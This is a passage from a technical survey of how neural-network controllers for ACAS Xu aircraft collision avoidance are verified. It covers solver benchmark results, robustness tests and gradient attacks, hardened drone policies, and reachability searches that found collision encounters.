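Reluplex proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours altogether, and timed out on the other four. It proved properties 3 and 4 on all 42 networks tested for each, taking about eight hours for property 3 and three and a half for property 4. It reported counterexamples to property 2 on nearly all of the 36 networks tested.

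The change since then is clearest in the six properties that concern a single network. The 2026 times are for vibecheck and exclude its 1.7-second start-up time.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 5.9 seconds |
| 6 | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 8.4 seconds |
| 7 | No answer | Refuted in 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | Refuted in 11 hours | Refuted in 1.3 seconds |
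| 9 | Proved in 28 hours | Proved in 4.8 seconds |
| 10 | Proved in 5.5 hours | Proved in 4.6 seconds |

Part of the gain comes from hardware, since Vibecheck ran on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU. But most of the improvement on property 6 seems to come from better algorithms, chiefly tighter bounds and better ways of splitting the problem. Another entrant, nnenum from Stony Brook University, proved the property in 36 seconds on 64 virtual processors without a GPU. Even if all 64 were busy throughout, that is under 40 minutes of processor time, compared with 50 hours for Reluplex.

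Refutations became fast because current tools usually start with a quick search for a counterexample and attempt a proof only if the search fails. α,β-CROWN refuted most of the false properties in about a third of a second each.

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* adds the whole set to the company's worked example on these networks.

### How hard the benchmark still is

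In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT (from the French research institute CEA List) each settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, failed to settle two. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, completed every proof but failed to find three of the counterexamples.

One of the hardest queries is property 2 on the network for a previous advisory of weak right and five seconds until loss of vertical separation. The property holds, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 12.9 seconds, vibecheck in 18.1 and NeuralSAT in 43. CORA and NNV did not prove it.

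SuperSimple never splits a problem, so its results give an idea of how much of the benchmark is easy. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. All 54 proofs were for properties 3 and 4, whose input boxes are small enough for the bounds to stay tight. It proved property 1 on none of the 45 networks because that property's box includes every direction and heading, and a solver still needs to split boxes that wide.

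The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how it is represented. Another 2026 benchmark, Relusplitter, takes existing queries, some of them from ACAS Xu, and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but has more units whose state the solver can't determine in advance. The set has 120 queries, including some on image classifiers. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all of them, and PyRAT solved 94.

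The 2026 competition added two more sets of 50 queries based on ACAS Xu, called "monotonic" and "isomorphic". Both use a new version of the competition's query language, which can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. The time limit was about 100 seconds per query.

| Tool | Monotonic: proved | Monotonic: refuted | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: refuted |
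|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 50 | 34 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 47 | 28 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | – | – |

Ladner and colleagues publish no description of either set. A monotonic function is one whose output never reverses direction as an input rises, but the name does not specify which input and output the queries concern, or over what range. Fifty refutations could mean that the networks behave erratically, or that the proposers chose properties that even the original table would not satisfy. The results are therefore informative only about the solvers. The isomorphic set separates the leading tools, which the ten standard properties no longer do. The monotonic set tests only the search for counterexamples, since no query in it turned out to be true.

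### What a refutation means

A refutation shows that the network can produce an unwanted output, not that aircraft will collide. In the counterexample to property 2, the network gives "clear of conflict" the worst of the five scores, and so advises a turn, although the intruder is slow and nine nautical miles away. Even if the two aircraft are flying straight at each other, they are at least 44 seconds apart, so the turn is early at best. If the intruder is behind the faster ownship, the turn is pointless. Either way, it is a nuisance, and in busy airspace it might take the ownship towards another aircraft. Whether it leads to a near mid-air collision depends on the advisories that follow.

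Some refutations are not evidence of a mistake. Properties 3 and 4 each fail on three networks, the same three that the 2017 Reluplex paper left out. These networks apply when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. An intruder straight ahead at a different altitude, with a minute or more to spare, is not an emergency, so clear of conflict is a sensible answer. The competition applies both properties to all 45 networks for uniformity, which adds six refutations to the total.

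Of the remaining 41, 39 are for property 2, one is for property 7 and one is for property 8. Property 7 is the most interesting because its box is the entire input range of its network. Somewhere in that range, the network advises a strong turn even though vertical separation will last another 100 seconds. Training may have introduced the fault by smoothing over abrupt changes in the table, or the network may have copied it from the table. A solver cannot determine which, because that requires looking up the same situation in the original table, which its developers did not publish with the networks.

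### How likely a violation is

A single counterexample refutes a property, however few of the inputs in the box violate it. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often property 2 fails on nine of the networks. They assumed that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and calculated bounds on the probability that the property holds.

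Their method cuts the input space into boxes and uses CROWN bounds to look for boxes in which every input satisfies the property, or every input violates it. It samples the network first to find roughly where good outputs give way to bad ones, so that it can make small cuts near this boundary and leave large boxes elsewhere. The probability *P*(*H*) of an input falling in a box *H* is easy to calculate for a Gaussian distribution, which gives:

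$$\sum_{\text{safe } H} P(H) \;\le\; P(\text{property holds}) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{unsafe } H} P(H)$$

For the network with a previous advisory of weak right and no time left before loss of vertical separation, the safe boxes held 92.3 per cent of the probability and the unsafe ones 2.8 per cent. The remaining 4.9 per cent lay in boxes the method had not classified. The probability of a violation is therefore between 2.8 and 7.7 per cent. Across the nine networks, the upper limit on this probability ranged from 1.5 to 8.7 per cent.

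On some networks, violations are so rare that the method measured none. One is the network for a previous strong right turn and five seconds until loss of vertical separation. Li and colleagues found no unsafe boxes large enough to affect the sixth decimal place of the violation probability, so it lies between zero and 2.7 per cent. Competition tools did find a violation, but CORA needed 44.5 seconds and NeuralSAT found none in time. The competition counts this as a refutation, just as it does for a network that fails several per cent of the time.

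The calculation took between 47 and 386 seconds per network with a GPU. ProbStar, an earlier method, was slower on all nine networks and left wider gaps between its upper and lower limits. Plain branch and bound, which repeatedly halves a box along its longest side, did not finish within two hours on any of them.

These percentages depend on an assumed distribution, not a record of where aircraft actually meet, so 5 per cent here does not mean 5 per cent of encounters. Li and colleagues also describe a violation as the clear-of-conflict advisory having the lowest score, whereas the standard property forbids it from having the highest. The wording is probably a slip, because taken literally, their results would mean that these networks order a turn more than 90 per cent of the time for a slow and distant intruder, which is hard to believe.

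### What a proof means

If the solver is sound and its arithmetic is exact, the proof of property 1 rules out counterexamples anywhere in the property's input box for all 45 networks. The proof's usefulness still depends on how well people chose the property and the box.

Property 1 limits the score for clear of conflict but not the other four scores. A network can therefore satisfy it and still select a strong turn by giving that turn a lower score. Of the networks that satisfy property 1, 39 violate property 2 in the same box, so they do select turns there.

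Property 3 looks more like a safety guarantee, because it requires the network to order a turn when an intruder is coming straight at the ownship, but it applies only when the aircraft are less than a second from meeting. Its input ranges put them at most 1,800 ft apart and closing at 1,940 ft/s or more. Even if the ownship instantly began a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, it would move only about 22 ft sideways before they met, and avoiding a near mid-air collision takes 500 ft of horizontal separation. The solvers' proof does not cover the preceding twenty or thirty seconds, when a turn could have helped.

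Property 4 is a little better because the ownship is overtaking the intruder, which leaves three to nine seconds, enough for a turn to have a real effect. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each cover only one of the 45 networks. The proofs still have some value, since a network that failed property 3 outside the three exempt cases would clearly have something wrong with it. But neither a score of 139 out of 186 nor a rise in that score measures how safe the networks are.

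*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that gets candidate properties from the network itself. The tool runs the network on many inputs, records which units in a chosen hidden layer are active, and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from that pattern. Each path through the tree gives a rule, for example that the network gives a particular answer whenever two particular units are active and a third is inactive. The rule is only a guess that fits the data, so the tool uses the solver Marabou to try to prove it for a whole region of inputs. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the region.

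Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that reads handwritten digits. In 15 seconds, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 that had matched 4,332 of the training images. For a rule about the digit 2, Marabou excluded six of the nine wrong answers and ran out of time on the other three, after 20 minutes in all.

For ACAS Xu, they propose using such rules to split a proof in two. Suppose the property is "if the input satisfies *A*, the output satisfies *B*", and the tool has found a pattern σ in a middle layer that guarantees *B*. The solver can then prove separately that *A* always produces σ, using only the first part of the network, and that σ always produces *B*, using only the rest. Each part has fewer ReLUs than the whole network. The second proof can also be reused. For example, one pattern might serve for both properties 3 and 4, because both forbid the clear-of-conflict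 advisory. The method fails if some inputs in *A* reach *B* through a different pattern, even though the property is true.

Solvers now check the standard properties in seconds, so verifying these networks hardly requires the shortcut. The rules may be more useful as a source of properties that nobody thought to write down. But an engineer can't judge a pattern of active units directly, so someone would still have to work out which encounters it corresponds to and whether the network's advice in them is right.

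## Small changes to the numbers a controller receives

To write a property such as "turn if an intruder is straight ahead", an engineer has to know what the controller should do in that situation. An engineer needs much less of this knowledge to specify local robustness, which only requires the controller to give the same advisory at a chosen input and at every input close to it, whatever that advisory is. In the experiments below, researchers changed the inputs directly in software, not by radio.

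### Local robustness and gradient attacks

Write *N*(*x*) for the advisory that network *N* gives at input *x*. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network δ-locally robust at a point *x*₀ if:

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \|x - x_0\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(x_0)$$

The double bars stand for the size of the change. Most studies measure this size by the largest change to any single input, so all the inputs may change at once, each by up to δ. The inputs need scaling first, usually so that each input's range has a width of 1. Otherwise a change of 1 could mean one foot of distance but one radian (about 57 degrees) of angle. A solver can check the property like any other single-decision property, using a small box around *x*₀ as the input set. Repeating the check with different values of δ gives the largest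 δ for which the property holds.

A gradient attack looks for a violation without a solver, usually in a fraction of a second. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input, that gives how fast some quantity changes as that input rises. Let *J*(*x*) be a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from its original decision. The gradient-sign attack changes every input by the full permitted amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

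$$x^{\text{adv}} = x_0 + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_0)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size η and recalculates the slopes after each one:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k)\big)\Big)$$

If an input has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Both attacks need the network's weights or a good copy of the network.

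An example with invented numbers shows how large a change might be necessary. Suppose that an ACAS Xu network gives advisory A a score 0.006 lower than the runner-up, B, and so chooses A. Let *g* be B's score minus A's. Suppose also that the slopes of *g* for the five scaled inputs, ignoring their signs, add up to 0.3. If every input moves by δ in the harmful direction, then:

$$g = 0.006 - 0.3\,\delta$$

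This reaches zero at δ = 0.02, so the smallest change that flips the decision is 2 per cent of each input's range. The distance would have to be wrong by about 1,215 of 60,760 ft, each angle by 7.2 degrees, the ownship's speed by 22 ft/s and the intruder's by 24 ft/s, all at the same moment. An attacker who could alter only the distance would have to change it by more. If distance accounted for 0.1 of the 0.3, the change would have to be 6 per cent of its range, or about 3,650 ft.

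The calculation is exact only if the network is linear throughout the box. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, prove the corresponding result for a network that estimates how well a flight will go. Their one-step formula gives the exact worst case if the box lies within a single linear region. Otherwise, its possible error grows with the difference in slopes between regions. So although a successful attack disproves local robustness at that radius, a failed one doesn't prove it, because a flip may lie in a region the attack never reached.

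### Tests on the ACAS Xu networks

The Reluplex paper tests one of the 45 networks at five arbitrary points. It appears to measure δ on the scaled inputs, which gives the conversions below.

| δ | Change in distance | Change in each angle | Points proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,076 ft | 36° | 3 of 5 |
| 0.075 | 4,557 ft | 27° | 3 of 5 |
| 0.05 | 3,038 ft | 18° | 3 of 5 |
| 0.025 | 1,519 ft | 9° | 5 of 5 |
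| 0.01 | 608 ft | 3.6° | 5 of 5 |

At three of the points, the advisory stayed the same even if the distance was wrong by a nautical mile. At the other two, the solver found a change in the advisory at 0.05 and proved that there was none at 0.025. These are large margins, but five points are far too few to estimate how much of the input space has margins this large.

In their follow-up paper, Katz and colleagues limited how much the scores could change instead of requiring the advisory to stay the same. No advisory's score could change by ε or more when the inputs moved by up to δ. They again tested five points on one network, with δ fixed at 0.018, or about 1,100 ft of distance. Three points passed with ε = 0.01, four with 0.02 and all five with 0.03. The slowest proof took 10.6 hours on one machine and 2.5 hours on five machines.

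This kind of proof rules out a change of advisory only if the best advisory leads the runner-up by at least 2ε, because the best score could worsen by almost ε while the runner-up's improves by as much. The lead of 0.006 in the invented example would be too small for any of the three values.

In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) chose their test regions by clustering 2.66 million inputs with known correct advisories for one ACAS Xu network, splitting any cluster that contained more than one advisory. This gave 7,100 clusters with at least two inputs. In the 40 densest, they used Reluplex to search for any input near the centre that received a different advisory, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

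Reluplex proved 18 clusters safe and found adversarial inputs in six. In nine others, it ruled out some of the wrong advisories but ran out of time on the rest. It reached no conclusion in three. The paper does not account for the remaining four.

Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that each of the 18 proofs of safety holds only for the part of the cluster that the solver checked. The clustering measured straight-line distance, which Reluplex could not represent, so the solver used the sum of the changes to the five inputs instead. A region defined this way fills only about 5 per cent of a five-dimensional ball with the same radius.

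After seeing the six clusters with adversarial inputs, the networks' developers asked for a stricter test. It would count a flip only if the intruder's relative heading and both aircraft's speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. Under this test, two clusters had no flips, but in the other four the network still made errors such as ordering a strong left turn instead of a strong right. The developers agreed that these were mistakes but considered them border cases of little importance.

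### Every controller has boundaries

If a controller gives different advisories in two situations, and the first situation is gradually changed into the second, the advisory must switch somewhere along the way. At that point, an arbitrarily small change flips it. This is true of any controller with continuous inputs and a fixed list of advisories, including a lookup table, a set of hand-written rules and an ideal controller. A flip alone is therefore not evidence of danger, or even of a fault.

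Katz and colleagues write that a point deep inside a region should tolerate large changes, but that near a boundary it may be acceptable for a point to tolerate only a tiny δ. They also proposed a global version of their score-based definition, which compares every pair of nearby inputs in a region. Checking it requires the solver to analyse two copies of the network at once, which in 2017 it could do only for networks with a few dozen units.

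Two later papers also try to assess robustness beyond individual inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) considers every possible input, including meaningless noise. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that typical networks are not strictly robust everywhere, and estimates how robust a network is on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. The second approach seems more useful for a collision avoidance system, though its estimate depends on which encounters the distribution makes likely.

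The controller's scores give another reason to ignore switches between advisories near a decision boundary. The two best advisories have equal scores at the boundary and nearly equal scores close to it, so if the scores are accurate, switching between them there makes little or no difference.

This argument covers one decision, but an attacker may interfere every second. Let *s*ₜ be the true situation at time *t* and *a*ₜ the advisory that the controller issues after the interference. With exact scores *Q*, where higher is better as in the Bellman equation, the expected loss over the encounter is:

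$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(\max_a Q(s_t,a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

Each term is the gap in score between the best advisory and the one issued. The first few gaps may be tiny, but if the false data keep suppressing a turn, the aircraft get closer and the gaps grow. In the earlier scoring example, where a turn cuts the chance of a near mid-air collision from 60 to 10 per cent, the gap is 0.49.

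A wide gap also protects the controller. With the slopes from the invented example, an attacker would have to change every input by more than its entire range to overcome a gap of 0.49. The harm an attacker can do therefore depends on how steeply the network's scores change with its inputs in dangerous situations, and on how long small errors can delay a turn before the gap becomes too wide to overcome.

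The developers of Reluplex noted that the ACAS Xu networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so one second of false data could flip the advisory and start a turn that continues after the data are correct again.

None of the ACAS Xu tests above measured such effects. Reluplex's developers looked for flips, as did Gopinath and colleagues, while Katz and colleagues measured changes in scores. The studies that did measure such effects concern a different type of controller.

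### Attacks on learned separation policies

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding good outcomes and penalizing bad ones. The resulting controller is called a policy. The policies in these studies do not imitate a lookup table, as the ACAS Xu networks do, and most of them must both reach a destination and avoid traffic. Their failure rates therefore do not apply to ACAS Xu, but the experiments do test whether small errors can accumulate into a near mid-air collision.

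In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to fly one aircraft across a flat airspace in which other aircraft follow fixed routes. Every second, the policy chooses a speed change and a turn. It uses one network to score each action for safety and another to score it for progress towards the target. With ten routes and no attack, the aircraft had a near mid-air collision in 2.0 per cent of 500 test flights, compared with 11.8 to 15 per cent for three simpler designs.

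The researchers applied the gradient-sign formula to the safety network, with ε = 0.03 in the policy's input units. One version of the attack altered the inputs at every time step, and another altered them only when the policy strongly preferred its best action to its worst, because the researchers expected mistakes at those moments to do the most harm. The second version attacked about a quarter of the time steps and raised the near mid-air collision rate as much as attacking all of them.

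This is the clearest evidence that the timing of errors matters. It also shows that a strong preference did not protect this policy from small changes, though it would have if the scores had been less steep. Attacks on the progress network also raised the collision rate, because the aircraft took longer to arrive and so spent more time in traffic.

The timed attack had much less effect on the three simpler policies. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weaker policy's inaccurate scores are a poor guide to when an error would do harm. They recommend keeping a controller's internal structure secret but did not test a defence. Secrecy would not help against an attacker who had a good copy of the controller.

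### Training and switching as defences

The most direct defence is to include the attack in training. Zongo and colleagues did this for small delivery drones that all use the same policy. The drones follow two routes of about 10 km each that cross and later merge. Each drone can only speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and it relies on satellite-derived positions for itself and up to five neighbours. At each time step, with probability *R*, the simulated attacker shifts the positions by up to 60 m along each axis, the speeds by up to 2 m/s and the headings by up to 5 degrees.

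In 100 simulated episodes at each setting, the ordinary policy had almost no near mid-air collisions until *R* reached about 0.25, and the hardened policy had almost none until about 0.35. At *R* = 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 per episode and the hardened one about 5. A near mid-air collision here means a separation of 100 m or less, rather than the usual 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

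The position errors are large on that scale. If the attacker shifts two drones in opposite directions, their relative position can be wrong by up to 170 m. Yet even the ordinary policy worked when a quarter of its inputs were false, probably because it received correct data in most of the other seconds and could undo a bad speed change.

The defence adds two penalties to training. One discourages the policy from acting differently on true and false data, and the other keeps it close to the original policy when the data are true. Both were necessary, because with only the first, the drones had many near mid-air collisions even without an attack.

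Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on how much expected reward the attack can cost:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

*Q*max is the largest possible score, and *B* measures how much the policy's choices differ between true and false data. The experiments used γ = 0.99, so the fraction is about 35 at *R* = 0.35. The limit falls below *Q*max only if *B* is below roughly 0.0004. The formula is a reason to make *B* small, but it does not limit the number of near mid-air collisions.

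The simulated attacker is also weaker than "worst case" implies. It chooses the false observation with the lowest estimated value, which tends to be one where the traffic looks dangerous. An attacker who wanted a collision might do better to make the traffic look far away. The simulated attacker also decides anew each second whether to falsify the data, whereas a real one would more likely shift the reported position steadily in one direction. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink against such persistent attacks, and they did not compare the policy with other defences.

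*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes a drone that switches between several policies during flight while avoiding moving obstacles in three dimensions. Panda and Guo trained one policy normally and four with an adversary controlling between 10 and 40 per cent of each action. The switching method favours the policy whose value estimates the attack has shifted least, and gives old evidence less weight so that it can adapt when the attack changes.

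Panda and Guo tested switching over 100 episodes with four obstacles, against 50-step PGD attacks with ε = 2.0 and 2.5. The drone's whole route is about 13 units long and its protective radius is 1.5 units, so these errors are not small if ε is in the same units. Switching produced about 5 per cent more conflict-free flights than adversarial training, an existing defence, and about 10 per cent more than another hardened method. It also improved the average reward by 50 per cent. On conflicts alone, its lead over adversarial training was marginal, and adversarial training gave more consistent results. Panda and Guo also tested a small bias in the drone's position, but for that test they report only rewards, which combine safety with path length.

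They call the system "antifragile", meaning that it improves under attack. Their proof differentiates both sides of an inequality, which does not preserve the inequality. Its conclusion also contradicts their assumptions, because it requires the reward to keep rising at a rate that never falls to zero, but they assume the reward is bounded. The experiments support a modest benefit from switching, but not the claim that the system improves under attack.

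Defences can fail badly against attacks they were not trained on. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, gave several policies a position that was wrong by a constant amount throughout the flight. With the best existing defence, the aircraft reached its destination within 500 steps in only 20 to 24 per cent of flights. A policy with no defence did better, so hardening a policy against one kind of error had apparently made it worse at handling another.

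Their method trains a policy on gradient attacks of increasing strength while keeping the errors in its value estimates similar from one stage to the next. The policy completed 99 to 100 per cent of flights under the constant bias, although its training included no constant bias. They also tested a bias that grows gradually near an obstacle and makes the obstacle seem farther away. Most policies still arrived at their destinations, but the new one needed up to 22 per cent fewer steps than the best existing defence.

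Panda and colleagues chose the final version from three candidates using deconfliction tests, which may have inflated the results if those tests resembled the final ones. They caution that completing a flight does not measure safety, since a drone can pass too close to other traffic and still reach its destination.

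## Proofs and counterexamples over a whole encounter

The ACAS Xu networks make a chain of about sixty decisions in a one-minute encounter. To prove that no such chain ends in a near mid-air collision, a tool has to follow every situation the two aircraft could be in, all at once. Researchers have completed such proofs for some speeds and starting positions and found collisions for others.

### Reachability, forwards and backwards

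A forward analysis starts with all the permitted starting situations and works out where the aircraft could be after one second, two seconds and so on. If *R*ₜ is the reachable set after *t* seconds, the next one is:

$$R_{t+1} = \bigcup_a \{\,F_a(s) : s \in R_t,\; N(s) = a\,\}$$

*N*(*s*) is the network's advisory in situation *s*, and *F*ₐ(*s*) is the situation one second later if the ownship flies advisory *a*. The tool splits the current set of situations by advisory, moves each part forward according to the physics of flight, and combines the results into the next set. The controller is safe if none of these sets overlaps the set of near mid-air collisions.

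Exact reachable sets soon become too complicated to store, because the network keeps splitting them and the turns bend them. Most tools therefore enclose each set in a simpler, slightly larger shape, such as a box, a method called over-approximation. The larger shape contains every situation the aircraft could be in, so if it never includes a near mid-air collision, the aircraft cannot have one.

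If the larger shape does touch one, that result shows very little. Suppose the intruder is between 50 ft below and 50 ft above the ownship, and the controller climbs if the intruder is below and descends otherwise. Once the ownship has moved 200 ft, the intruder is 200 to 250 ft either below or above it. A tool that encloses both possibilities in one interval gets everything from 250 ft below to 250 ft above, which includes a collision. No starting altitude leads to that collision, so the tool cannot produce a flight path as a counterexample. A tool that keeps a separate interval for each advisory avoids the false alarm and completes the proof.

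A backward analysis starts from the near mid-air collisions. For a set *S* of bad situations and an advisory *a*, it finds the situations one second earlier that lead into *S*:

$$P_a(S) = \{\,s : F_a(s) \in S,\; N(s) = a\,\}$$

The backward search repeats this step until it reaches a permitted starting situation or no earlier situations remain. If every step is exact, a chain that reaches a starting situation is a real flight path to a collision. The search also skips the great majority of encounters, in which the aircraft never come near each other.

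### Tracing collisions back to their start

Bak and Tran searched backwards through encounters flown by the ACAS Xu networks. They kept the ideal conditions described earlier: perfect sensors, instant compliance, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. Every encounter began with the intruder beyond the networks' range of 60,760 ft. The two aircraft either flew at the same altitude throughout or closed vertically at a constant rate.

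Under these conditions the motion is easy to reverse. If the ownship turns at a fixed rate for one second, its new position and velocity are a linear function of the old ones, so multiplying by a matrix takes the aircraft back exactly one second. The network is harder to reverse because a solver would have to find every input that produces a given advisory.

Bak and Tran avoided this by changing the controller. They rounded the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds before passing them to the network, a step called quantisation. All situations that round to the same values then get the same advisory, which running the network once reveals. This works for a network of any size or type, and it makes the controller behave like a large lookup table.

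The first search rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. Only relative position and heading matter, so Bak and Tran placed the intruder at a fixed point, flying east, at the moment of the collision. They then divided all the possible near mid-air collisions into pieces:

- 4 squares of 500 ft, which cover the circle around the intruder
- 11 ranges of ownship speed and 12 of intruder speed
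- 240 ranges of ownship heading
- 5 previous advisories
- 2 vertical cases, same altitude or converging

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

For each piece, the algorithm does the following:

1. It reverses the last second of flight to find where the aircraft must have been.
2. It lists the rounded situations that cover this earlier set and runs the network on each, once for every advisory that might have come before.
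3. It discards the situations in which the network would have ordered something else.
4. If one of the remaining situations lies beyond 60,760 ft, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. Otherwise it goes back another second.

If no situations remain, nothing leads to that piece. If this happens for all 1,267,200 pieces, the quantised system is safe.

A path to a collision in the quantised system may not exist in the original, so Bak and Tran replayed each such path with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay was safe, they made the rounding finer and searched again. They proved that this procedure eventually either proves some quantised version safe or finds a collision in the original system, but a safe quantised version does not imply that the original networks are safe.

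### The collisions

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision within a minute. The original networks also led to collisions. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail, two from this search and two from later searches over narrower ranges of speed.

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder crosses from the left | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s |
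| Intruder overtakes from behind | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s |
| Fast ownship, altitudes converging | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s |
| Slower intruder, same altitude | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 159 s |

The overtaking case is the most worrying, because the system causes the collision. The intruder starts ten nautical miles behind the ownship. Its straight path passes about 2,200 ft to the ownship's right, and the ownship is slowly moving away from that path. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass about 4,250 ft apart. After seven seconds, with the intruder still nine nautical miles away, the network issues an advisory for a weak right turn, towards the intruder's path. It gives the same advisory 47 times in a row, then a mixture of strong and weak right turns. By the end, the ownship has turned almost 90 degrees and is 254 ft from the intruder.

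Bak and Tran note that the usual measure of risk can hide such cases. It compares the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters, so a system scores well if it prevents far more collisions than it causes.

In the crossing case, the aircraft start on course to pass within about 490 ft of each other. The network orders a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but they still come within 309 ft of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this by letting the ownship turn earlier. Based on the published starting positions, however, the problem seems to be the direction of the turn. The right turn took the ownship across the intruder's path just as the intruder arrived. Even a weak left turn, held from the same moment, would have kept the ownship at least 2,700 ft from that path.

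When the vertical separation runs out, the fast ownship is 498.5 ft from the other aircraft horizontally, just under the 500 ft limit. Bak and Tran think the ownship would have avoided the collision if it had stopped turning right a few seconds earlier.

The fourth case has the most ordinary speeds, about 66 knots for the ownship and 231 for the intruder. Shortly before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The input for its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although its actual direction has hardly changed, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. If they are right, the fault lies partly in how the designers encoded the network's inputs.

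### Where safety holds

Most of the early counterexamples had a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With finer rounding (250 ft for positions and 50 ft/s for speeds), the algorithm checked 3.7 million pieces in 32 minutes and proved the quantised system safe at these speeds. The system was unsafe at 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the range that produced the fast-ownship collision.

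This proof has little practical value. A speed of 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises, and the proof applies to the rounded controller rather than the original. Bak and Tran also check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can cover over 2,000 ft between checks, and the circle they must not enter is 1,000 ft across. The proof therefore does not strictly rule out a collision between checks, although the search would probably catch a nearly identical encounter in which a check falls inside the circle, because the starting positions vary continuously. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

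They also assume that the controller tracks the intruder from ten nautical miles out. The proof does not cover an intruder that the sensors first detect at two miles, which would start the encounter inside the networks' range with no previous turns.

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved safety for HCAS and VCAS, their simplified systems, by working forwards. They divided the inputs into small cells and used solvers to find every advisory that the network could give in each cell. They then followed all those advisories at once, over a range of possible aircraft motions. In HCAS, for instance, a strong turn can be from 2 to 4 degrees per second, and an aircraft with no advisory may turn at up to 1.5 degrees per second in either direction.

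For HCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart, more than twice the required distance. The proof no longer held when they slightly relaxed the limits on how the aircraft could move. A margin of over 500 ft should survive a slight change, so either the wider limits led to different advisories or the over-approximation grew quickly. A forward analysis of this kind cannot show which happened, so they call the resulting encounters "potentially unsafe". They also showed that a designer can restore a guarantee by adding online costs or by reducing the penalty for alerts, so that the system turns earlier. The method can also allow for pilot delay and sensor error, which Bak and Tran left out.

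The main limitation of the HCAS result is that it fixes the speeds at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder, so it does not cover encounters with the much faster aircraft that the ACAS Xu networks failed against. Bak and Tran ran their method on the ACAS Xu networks at these two speeds and proved the quantised system safe in 61 seconds. That is about two processor-hours even if all 128 of their processors were busy throughout, whereas the HCAS proof took 227 processor-hours for 74 million cells. The HCAS result is stronger, however, because it covers the actual networks and a range of turn rates.

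### Ten encounters with the original networks

*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the ACAS Xu networks without rounding their inputs and defined ten whole-encounter properties. Each requires the aircraft to stay more than 500 ft apart after starting on a collision course at the same altitude, with the intruder flying straight.

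| Intruder's starting position | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Starting distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly left | 955 | 1,050 | 43,736 |
| Directly behind | 463 | 900 | 43,736 |
| Behind, to the right | 100 | 200 | 43,736 |
| Behind, to the left | 205 | 600 | 43,736 |
| Ahead, to the left | 362 | 300 | 43,736 |
| Directly right | 609 | 750 | 43,736 |
| Ahead, to the right | 1,146 | 1,145 | 87,472 |
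| Ahead, to the right | 636 | 450 | 43,736 |
| Directly ahead, flying away | 497 | 60 | 43,736 |
| Directly ahead, approaching | 600 | 600 | 120,000 |

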